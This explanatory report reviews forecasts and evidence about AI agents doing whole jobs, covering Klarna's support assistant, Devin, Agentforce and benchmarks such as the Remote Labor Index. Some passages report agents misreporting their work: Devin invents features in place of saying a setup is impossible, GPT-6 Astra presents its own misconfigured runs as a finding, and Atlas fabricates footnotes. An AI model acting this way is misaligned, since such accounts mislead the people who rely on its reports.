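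The agents did worst at publishing an article, a dull chore that takes Ho two hours. Claude couldn't copy a whole document from Google Docs and at one point began reading it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and its cursor once hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. An agent can retry after a harmless mistake, but someone has to watch it when a mistake could publish the article, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the chore.

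Ho expected AI to be able to do the last of these tasks around early 2029, but didn't expect to lose the job then. AI would be doing large parts of the current work, and Ho would have moved on to managing agents and doing whatever they still did badly. Ho expected this arrangement to last "a handful more years", which puts the forecast for the whole job in the early or middle 2030s, not far from Karpathy's.

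If the three chances were independent, the chance of at least one success by the end of 2026 would be about 23%. The odds for the website were probably too low, because Ho had assumed that the 50% time horizon would reach about a day by December, and Opus 4.6 got halfway there almost immediately. The short trials may also have understated what the agents could do, since Ho acknowledged that heavier users could get more out of them. Epoch has since run a larger study of its own work. The dates by which Ho gave even odds of success have not yet arrived.

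### Underestimating tasks, overestimating jobs

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

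That rule fits Amodei's forecast about code reasonably well, at least inside Anthropic. It doesn't fit Suleyman's one-year forecast about running a business, which is much more like a job than a task like writing code. He made that forecast before the period Todd covers, and it still hasn't come true.

Karpathy, Cotra and the superforecasters underestimated how quickly models would get better at tasks, particularly in software and maths, while Suleyman and Altman overestimated how soon those abilities would let models run a business or change what companies produce. Patel has similarly argued that models become impressive faster than they become useful, and most of the record fits that pattern.

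Both mistakes are easy to make because a job needs many abilities at once. Suppose it needs four, and each has an 80% chance of being good enough by a certain year. If the four are independent, the chance of having them all by then is only 41%. A forecaster who gave each a 60% chance would have underestimated every ability but still been right that an AI employee probably wouldn't arrive by that year. Abilities tend to improve together, which raises the chance, but a lasting weakness in just one, such as continual learning, can still keep an AI from doing the whole job.

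Two results from the AI Digest survey are exceptions. Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench, which tests only ability, and much too pessimistic about revenue, which depends on how useful customers find AI.

The cautious forecasters also have a better record on jobs partly because of the dates they chose. Suleyman and Altman named years that have already passed, while Karpathy and Ho made forecasts about the 2030s. So far, Karpathy and Ho have been right only that no AI employee would arrive by 2026.

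## Companies that announced AI employees: Klarna, Cognition and Salesforce

Some companies announced that AI already held jobs while forecasters were still debating when it would be able to. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant did the work of 700 people. Cognition, a start-up, invited customers to hire Devin, its AI software engineer. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, began marketing "digital labor".

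In announcements like these, companies tend to conflate the share of requests an AI system handles, the share of the job it does, and the number of people who no longer have that job. Requests are the easiest to count and usually give the most impressive figure.

### How Klarna arrived at 700

On 27 February 2024 Klarna (2024) reported on the first month of an assistant built with OpenAI. It had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", meaning human agents. Customers were as satisfied as before, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

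Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, explained the figures in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought its customer service from outside firms and had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average. The AI assistant, which handled 67% of chats, had reduced that need by 700 workers, or 23%. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those firms and what it now expected to pay them.

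Klarna's figure of 700 people, each working 160 hours a month, implies about three minutes of a person's attention for each of the 2.3 million conversations. That is believable, even though chats used to last 11 minutes, because support workers keep several chats open at once, as Siemiatkowski pointed out in Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, and much of a chat is waiting. If each conversation had occupied one person for the full 11 minutes, the assistant would have replaced about 2,600 people. Klarna's figure also implies that the drop from 11 minutes to 2 mostly saved customers' time.

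Some readers mistook the share of chats for a share of jobs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), published two days after the announcement, described Klarna as wanting to eliminate two-thirds of its customer support positions. Its author thought the bot was well written but doubted it would be as disruptive as Klarna claimed.

### Two-thirds of the chats, a quarter of the work

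An invented example shows how the two shares can differ so much. The 20 people on a support team each do 390 minutes of work a day, or 7,800 minutes in total.

| Work | Number per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chats | 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Difficult chats | 300 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Phone calls and disputes | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |

An AI system that takes over every simple chat handles two-thirds of the chats but saves 23% of the work (1,800 of the 7,800 minutes), equivalent to 4.6 people.

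The saving shrinks if the system doesn't solve some customers' problems. Suppose a tenth of its customers come back and each needs 15 minutes with a person. That adds 900 minutes of staff time and halves the saving to 2.3 people, even though the system answers just as many chats.

The reduction in work doesn't determine how many people lose their jobs. With no returning customers, the team has 6,000 minutes of work left. If the business then grows by 30%, the work rises to 7,800 minutes again, and the company needs all 20 people. In that case, it has avoided hiring more staff but hasn't cut any jobs.

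By the same reasoning, if Klarna's 3,000 support workers had only answered chats, each chat left to them would have needed about 6.6 times as much labour as one the assistant took. The real ratio was probably lower because some workers would have had other duties, but Siemiatkowski told Sequoia that there were many complex queries the assistant did not resolve well.

He also compared it to an employee who arrives every day having forgotten what Klarna is and how it works. Klarna therefore had to write manuals detailed enough for a stranger to follow. The manuals also helped the human support workers, so writing them might have improved Klarna's service somewhat even without the assistant.

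### Klarna's return to hiring people

In 2024 Siemiatkowski told Sequoia there was "no chance" of human support workers going away soon. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job because of the assistant, since the outside firms had plenty of other clients. He sounded bolder by the end of the year, when an AI-generated version of him presented Klarna's results. According to Fortune (2024), he said this was to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

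In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost in organising the work, and "what you end up having is lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

The change was smaller than it sounded, since Klarna kept its AI assistant. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing a group of remote employees in an "Uber-type of setup", and that Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the "few thousand" people it still used through outside firms. He clarified his comments later that month, and March's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025) treated the change as a refinement of Klarna's use of AI.

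That November Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. The number of people had risen only 22% in 21 months, while AI models had improved greatly. Klarna's business was also growing, and the value of purchases made through it was up 32% in its results for the last quarter of 2025. So the assistant may have been doing no larger a share of the support work than at its launch.

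### Klarna's employees and its costs

Klarna's own workforce has halved, but that decline is largely separate from the 700 support workers, who were never its employees. The company disclosed staff and cost figures when it filed to go public. Banking Dive reports the number of employees, and Fintech Takes reports the costs.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of the year | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 |
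| Cost of customer service and operations | $287 million | $240 million | $203 million |

These costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by $37 million in its first year. The $40 million forecast could still be right, since Klarna measured it against a budget, not the previous year. But outsiders can't tell how much of the fall the assistant caused, so the forecast counts as "partly met" at most.

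In the filing, Klarna attributed the fall in staff to a decision to shrink and to use AI to become more efficient. It stopped hiring in October 2023 and let people leave without replacing them. But it lost 21% of its staff during 2023, most of them probably before hiring stopped. An earlier round of about 800 job cuts, in 2022, was unrelated to AI. Siemiatkowski told CBS that it followed a change in investors' mood and that none of those people worked in customer service.

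Klarna also predicted in the filing that its workforce would keep shrinking, and it did, to about 2,907 people in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. In February 2026 Klarna reported revenue per employee of $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 figure, and credited "the right technology and the right talent". Revenue had doubled over the same period, which would have doubled revenue per employee even with no change in staff.

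Klarna (2026) reported that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12% higher than a year earlier, though it made a net loss of $65 million. Klarna has shown that it can run a larger business with far fewer employees. Its AI assistant accounts for a smaller part of that change, which is less visible because the people affected work for other companies.

### Devin's launch

Cognition's claim was more ambitious, because software engineers do a much wider range of work than answering chats. In March 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could make thousands of decisions in a row, learn over time and fix its own mistakes. Wu, Cognition's chief executive, said Devin had completed real jobs on the freelance site Upwork. The announcement ended by inviting readers to "Hire Devin".

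Cognition's main evidence was that Devin solved 79 of 570 problems (13.86%) randomly sampled from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. The best earlier system working without help had scored 1.96%. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin received a description of each problem and a copy of the code, then had up to 45 minutes to work without further human input. Cognition then applied Devin's changes and ran the project's tests, all of which had to pass.

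Scoring was all-or-nothing, so Devin failed one problem that required the same code change for a whole group of datasets because it missed two of them. Another could not be solved without knowing the exact wording of an error message, which only the hidden test contained. When Cognition showed Devin the tests in advance, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 problems.

Devin was a large advance on earlier systems, but it failed six times out of seven on a benchmark that tested one part of an engineer's job. That score did not support the job title Cognition gave Devin in the same announcement.

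### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that their company, Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

| Type of task | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
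| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin's three successes all involved starting something new or doing research. In one, it moved data from one office program to another and guided the user through the menus for setting up access. It did not succeed in any of its nine attempts with existing code. That is consistent with its benchmark score, since an agent that solves 14% of problems has about a one in four chance of failing nine in a row.

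Some failed attempts to use Devin took longer than doing the work by hand. One engineer spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not allow, inventing features instead of reporting that it couldn't be done, as a good employee would have.

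Husain and colleagues were more worried that they couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete. Tasks that resembled its early successes failed, so the team couldn't limit Devin to work it could do. The trial was small, and Answer.AI relies on unusual programming tools that Devin handled badly even with documentation. A company with more conventional tools might have had better results.

In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, the engineer tuliren (2025) likened Devin to having three to five interns and considered $500 a month a good investment. The limit was about five because the engineer had to finish whatever Devin started, and one person could only keep up with so much. Tuliren still thought that engineers who worked closely with AI would stop worrying about their jobs.

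### Cognition's own review

About 18 months after launching Devin, Cognition published *Devin's 2025 performance review*, which rates the agent as senior at understanding existing code but junior at execution. Devin did best on tasks with clear requirements and easily checked results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. At one bank with hundreds of thousands of files to convert to a new system, Devin took three or four hours per file, compared with 30 to 40 for engineers.

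Cognition acknowledged that Devin could not take a vague project from start to finish using its own judgement. Devin usually got worse when people gave it more instructions partway through, whereas a human junior improves with coaching. It also couldn't manage people or deal with colleagues' feelings. Much of the difference between a worker and a tool lies in these abilities, and Cognition's frankness about Devin's weaknesses makes the rest of the review easier to believe.

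Customers accepted 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition credited part of the improvement to Devin's better handling of large codebases. Customers had probably also learned which tasks to give it, which would raise the rate even if Devin's ability hadn't changed. The rate covers only code changes, so it doesn't measure how much of an engineer's job Devin could do. Cognition estimated that engineers spend only 20% of their time writing code.

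### Devin in 2026

Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Devin was committing 89% of the code from the company's own engineers, and other agents the rest. By this measure, people at Cognition had stopped writing code. Yet in the same announcement Cognition advertised jobs and looked forward to a world with "many more software engineers".

Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue grew from $492 million in May to almost $900 million in early September. It passed $1 billion later that month, according to Shao (2026) in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*. Citigroup had 14,000 engineers using Devin. Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, told investors in October that the bank had cut its spending on technology suppliers by 30% in a year by bringing work in-house.

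Citigroup's 14,000 engineers still have jobs. If the bank's use of Devin has put anyone out of work, that person more likely worked for a supplier, just as Klarna's assistant reduced the need for other firms' workers. The 30% fall is in spending, so it doesn't show how many people were affected. Bringing work in-house can also create jobs at the bank.

In November Cognition released Devin Bots, which come much closer to being drop-in remote workers. A Bot joins a team's Slack as a member, keeps context for weeks, divides a project among other Devin agents and contacts people when it needs a decision. Engineers still set its goals, and administrators decide which code and tools it can use. Only dozens of customers had early access, so nobody outside the company can yet say whether a Bot works acceptably for months.

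Large companies also need help to use Devin widely. Cognition formed an alliance with the consultancy McKinsey that month, and McKinsey said scaling the product across 2,000 developers was "a completely different thing", according to Dina (2026) in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*.

Code quality was another limit, at least in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published that month, presented Cognition's own test of whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Lu and colleagues found that even the most capable models struggled, although newer models have come out since.

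Wu's description of Devin as a software engineer was wrong when he made it in March 2024, so it counts as a miss for that date. As of December 2026 it is partly true, because Devin does a large share of the coding at some companies under engineers' direction. Cognition's claims about Devin's job have become more modest as the product has improved. Its website still calls Devin the first autonomous software engineer, but the company says it aims to expand what people can do without "replacing meaningful work".

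### Salesforce's billion agents

Klarna was a Salesforce customer until it replaced the software with data tools it had built using AI. The switch saved about $2 million, which Siemiatkowski considered insignificant for investors, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). By then Salesforce was selling its own AI workers.

In September 2024, Salesforce announced Agentforce, a platform on which companies can build agents for customer service, sales and other work. Chief executive Marc Benioff said in the announcement that the company's vision was "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". This was a weaker claim than a forecast, though it included a number and a date. At Davos in January 2025, Benioff said that current chief executives would be the last to manage only human workers.

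In early December 2025, Salesforce published its last quarterly results before the deadline for its goal of a billion agents. It had made more than 18,500 Agentforce deals, of which over 9,500 were paid. To reach a billion, each paid deal would have had to produce more than 100,000 agents on average. Agentforce was bringing in about $540 million a year, which would be 54 cents per agent if there were a billion. Salesforce missed the goal by a very wide margin, unless every new conversation counts as a new agent. By that definition, a billion agents would mean a billion requests, which would not show how many jobs agents held.

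In a podcast interview that CNBC reported in September 2025, Benioff said he had cut Salesforce's own support department from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed fewer of them, and that AI agents were handling about half of customer conversations. That is a 44% cut in staff for half of the conversations, far more than Klarna's 23% for two-thirds. The AI agents could explain the whole cut only if they handled nearly their full share of the difficult cases.

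Salesforce said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into departments such as sales. The 4,000 figure therefore refers to posts in one department, and fewer than 4,000 people lost their jobs.

Customers also found that instructions alone didn't always control the agents. In December 2025 The Information reported on Vivint, a home security company that used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. Vivint had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't, and nobody could find out why. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem with a fixed rule that triggers the survey.

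## Tests of agents on freelance and office work

Companies that announce AI employees usually publish their own figures about work that outsiders can't inspect. To get better evidence, researchers have given agents assignments from real freelance and office jobs and compared the results with what a professional would deliver. Scores on these tests range from 3% to more than 70%, largely because the tests define success differently.

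### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

The Remote Labor Index, which introduced the automation rate, consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, the agent gets a recorded voiceover and must make a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company.

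Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork and ruled out 21 that didn't suit a standard test. They advertised a job in each of the other 43 and hired 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs each. The freelancers supplied 550 samples of past work, for about $41 per sample. After checking these for missing files and other problems, the researchers kept 207 and added 33 projects from other sources, many of them rarer kinds of work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

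The index can include long projects if someone can judge the result right away. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves clients or coworkers, such as tutoring and project management. They also excluded back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website that users never see, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web browser. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers agents' scores, since they are good at code, while excluding tutoring and project management probably raises them.

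The human standard is also higher than an average freelancer's work, because freelancers chose which samples to sell and few would have offered a job that the client had sent back. A second freelancer with the same brief might well fail to match the first. Nobody has measured how often that would happen, so the fair human score for judging an agent is unknown, but it is probably below 100%.

### How people judge the work

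Three evaluators independently compare the agent's version with the professional's, and the majority decides. Each has up to 20 minutes to open the files and judge whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equal to the professional's, or find it better. Work judged equal or better counts towards the automation rate.

In the original trial, evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because the agents failed at almost everything, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. The evaluators were not voting at random, since random votes at that rate would have produced a majority in favour of only about 0.3% of projects, well below the rates they recorded. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex,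 and the higher scores of 2026 depend on those harder judgements.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Most of the agents' failures were easy to see. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for. The successes were mainly in audio editing, simple images, written reports and interactive charts.

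| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
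| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column converts each rate into whole projects. The scores up to July are from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the November scores are from Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with other models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2's release to 9 November. The model almost doubled the previous best score at its "high" effort setting, although a higher setting was available.

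In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) estimates that the best score doubles roughly every three months. He also warns against reading 41.3% as the share of the world's jobs that AI could remove.

### Two scores for Fable 5

Sources give different figures for Fable 5's July result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder, in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, reported 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index, reported 15.8% in its post *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

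The first figure is based on only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The missing 22 were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels, and counting them all as failures would have lowered the figure to 14.6%.

These percentages match 35 successes out of 218, and the later figure matches 38 out of 240. If no earlier verdicts changed, Fable 5 succeeded on three of the remaining 22, slightly below its earlier rate. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

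### Bigger budgets and a critic

Part of the improvement in July came from a better setup. In 2025 an agent could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor if they needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs.

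The Center also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved results, but it did not measure the critic's effect separately from that of the larger budgets, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can be compared more directly, because both had a critic and a budget meant to be large enough for most projects.

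If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), while the professionals charged $633 on average. The real cost was lower because many projects would not have reached the limit. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project. A client could lower the cost further by giving agents only the kinds of work they usually complete, but would also have to pay someone to check the results.

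### An automated judge that was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge. It opened both versions in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work from four older systems, as people had. They then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
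|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. Its approval of any single project was much less reliable. People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed, even assuming it passed every project that people accepted.

Checking a 3D design properly means opening it in the design program and looking at the shapes, and agents are bad at operating such programs. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge that looks only at the picture would miss this.

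The critic may also have contributed to the problem. When an agent revises its work until an AI critic approves it, the remaining faults are ones an AI can't detect. The older systems probably worked without a critic. If so, the researchers set the judge's strictness using work whose faults were easier to spot.

OpenAI found a smaller problem with the automated grader for GDPval, its own test of office work. The grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Small errors can still change a score a lot when most work fails. The judge for the Remote Labor Index nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score by passing only about one in eight of the model's failures.

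A company that wanted one agent to supervise another would face the same difficulty, as Anthropic did with the chief executive agent in its office shop.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on AI succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. The Center looked for this pattern in the Remote Labor Index but found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it. In minutes, they finished some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

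The evidence that success rates stay flat as projects get longer is fairly weak. The three models tested in July had between 15 and 38 successes each, and the researchers divided those into bands of project length, so they could have missed a moderate trend. Different kinds of work also take different amounts of time. If the long projects included more coding and the short ones more music, for example, longer projects could be harder within each field without being harder overall.

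Still, the result weakens any forecast that uses agents' time horizon on software tasks to predict when they will be able to do all remote work, because an agent that can do programming that takes a person a month may be unable to do architectural drawing that takes an afternoon.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

After Ho's trial of agents on one researcher's tasks, Epoch AI built a larger set of tests called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, with no human help.

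*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every one of those tasks. The score may also overstate how much of the work the agents did, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones.

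Astra made its worst mistake in a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The mistake would be hard to catch from a rubric score. A manager who read only the conclusions would have been misled, and would have had to check how Astra set up the experiment to find the error.

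Fable 5.1 had trouble learning from examples. It had seen many of Epoch's charts, but when asked to design one, it included so much information that the point was hard to see. A human designer given the same assignment made a simple, clear chart. In general, models did best at coding and data analysis with clear instructions, and worst on tasks where they had to decide what mattered.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. Removing the task is good evidence of progress, but it also lowers the average score. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68%.

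Newer models also fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The standard is demanding, since people usually get comments on a first draft too. But Ho found in February that feedback doesn't always help.

### Other tests of office work

AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests agents on projects that represent weeks of office work, with the necessary information scattered across many files. Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of them. Anthropic reports much higher rubric scores for later models on version 1.1: 66.1% for Fable 5.2, 61.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 61.2% for Opus 5.5.

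The same test also gives each model an Elo rating, a measure from chess, by comparing models' work in pairs. Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1800, while Gemini 4 Carbon has 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work about three times in four, even though Gemini met slightly more of the requirements. The rubric evidently doesn't cover everything that makes one report better than another.

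Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests long professional workflows. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported in July 2026 that popular models had scored below 25% when researchers there tested them across more than 50 industries. Tech Jack Solutions gives a score of 22% for Fable 5. Snorkel AI lists a 47.5% pass rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, more than twice Fable 5's score, but some of the difference may come from changes in how the test was run or scored.

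Agents score higher on GDPval than on the other tests in this group. Its tasks, such as writing and administrative work, are common to many professions, and experts compare the agent's result with a professional's. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. Epoch AI pointed out in February that this apparent parity with experts had come with only muted economic effects.

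APEX-Agents is a test from researchers at Mercor, a hiring platform for AI-related work. Built In's *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents* describes its tasks, such as editing documents, writing presentations and combining information from two or more sources. When the test launched in January 2026, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks on the first attempt, though newer models probably do better.

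Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their test has 206 tasks in fields where they think the best models will matter most, such as chip design and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to follow the most advanced models, but the broader tests are better for judging forecasts about remote workers in general, who do many other kinds of work.

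GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues still thought it was bad at software engineering. An employer hiring for one job would learn little from the overall ranking.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Information the agent gets | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, fully solved | Scattered files | Every requirement met | 3% (Fable 5) |
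| APEX-Agents | Several sources | Whole task completed | 24% (best agent, January 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A brief and its files | As good as a professional's version | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Materials for a long workflow | Task passed | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A new employee's background | Share of requirements met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
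| AA-Briefcase, rubric | Scattered files | Share of requirements met | 66.1% (Fable 5.2) |
| GDPval | A self-contained task | As good as a professional's version, or better | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |

Partial credit makes the biggest difference to scores. Suppose a project has eight requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average rubric score will be 65%, but it will meet all eight only about 3% of the time (0.65⁸). The gap between the two AA-Briefcase results is similar. Real requirements are not independent, since an agent that misreads the brief will probably fail several at once, so this calculation shows only how such a gap can arise.

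The same calculation suggests why all-or-nothing scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. If the chance of meeting each requirement increases from 80% to 90%, the rubric score goes up by 10 points, but the share of projects that meet all eight requirements goes from 17% to 43%. Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index could have come from a moderate improvement across many parts of each project.

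Scattered information also makes a task harder. GDPval tasks come with the material the agent needs and a description of the result, so part of the work is already done. In AA-Briefcase, the agent has to work out which files matter, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

Visual work also lowers scores. GDPval consists mostly of document work, while the Remote Labor Index includes much 3D design, animation and architecture. An agent can easily reread a paragraph, but to check an animation it has to watch the result and notice errors such as a tree falling the wrong way. Agents were also weak at operating a desktop in 2025. GPT-5 completed four projects on the index when it worked through a command line and only two when it used a desktop, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

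### What the pace implies

Low scores on these tests go out of date quickly. Agents had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index by July 2026, but on 8 November a commenter on Epoch's report still cited 2.5% as the best result. Fable 5.2 came out the next day with a score of 41.3%.

The best score would pass 100% after two more doublings, so it is better to extend the trend using the odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds rose from about 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026, or by about 31% a month. At that pace, the automation rate would reach 78% in May 2027 and 90% by about the end of August.

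Those dates are probably too early. More than half of the rise came with a single model. The researchers also improved the set-up, and they can't keep improving it at the same rate. The remaining projects may also be the hardest. But even at half the pace, the best agent would complete about 80% of the projects by the end of 2027, the deadline for Aschenbrenner's AI co-worker.

An agent with that score would be a very good freelancer on jobs where the brief is perfect and never changes. None of these tests has an agent hold a job for months. In Epoch's test, each model starts with a new employee's background and has one attempt, so it can't learn on the job as an employee should over the first months. Vending-Bench covers a longer period, but in a simulation of one small business.

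To test directly whether an agent can do a job, researchers would have to employ it in a real role for at least three months and compare it with a new employee in the same role. They would need to count the hours managers spent on each and the mistakes that surfaced weeks later. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were released only two months apart, so by the end of such a trial, employers would probably have already replaced the model being tested.

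## Whether forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence

The best agent now completes about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has shown that an agent can hold an ordinary job for three months. Forecasters may have inferred from an agent's best work on bounded tasks that it could do a job acceptably week after week.

A forecaster mistook peak ability for sustained competence only if they reasoned from peak results and the agent fell short because it couldn't keep up good work. If the agent couldn't do the tasks even once, the forecaster overestimated its peak ability, which is a different mistake.

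### Who made the inference

Cognition most clearly mistook peak ability for sustained competence. In March 2024 it called Devin a software engineer when Devin had solved about one in seven problems on a coding test and finished some jobs on Upwork. The engineering lead at OpenAI who called Codex "a senior engineer" made a similar mistake. Suleyman partly made it too, since he reasoned from the strategies and adverts GPT-4 could already draft. He knew that agents lacked reliable memory and planning, but allowed only a year for them to acquire both.

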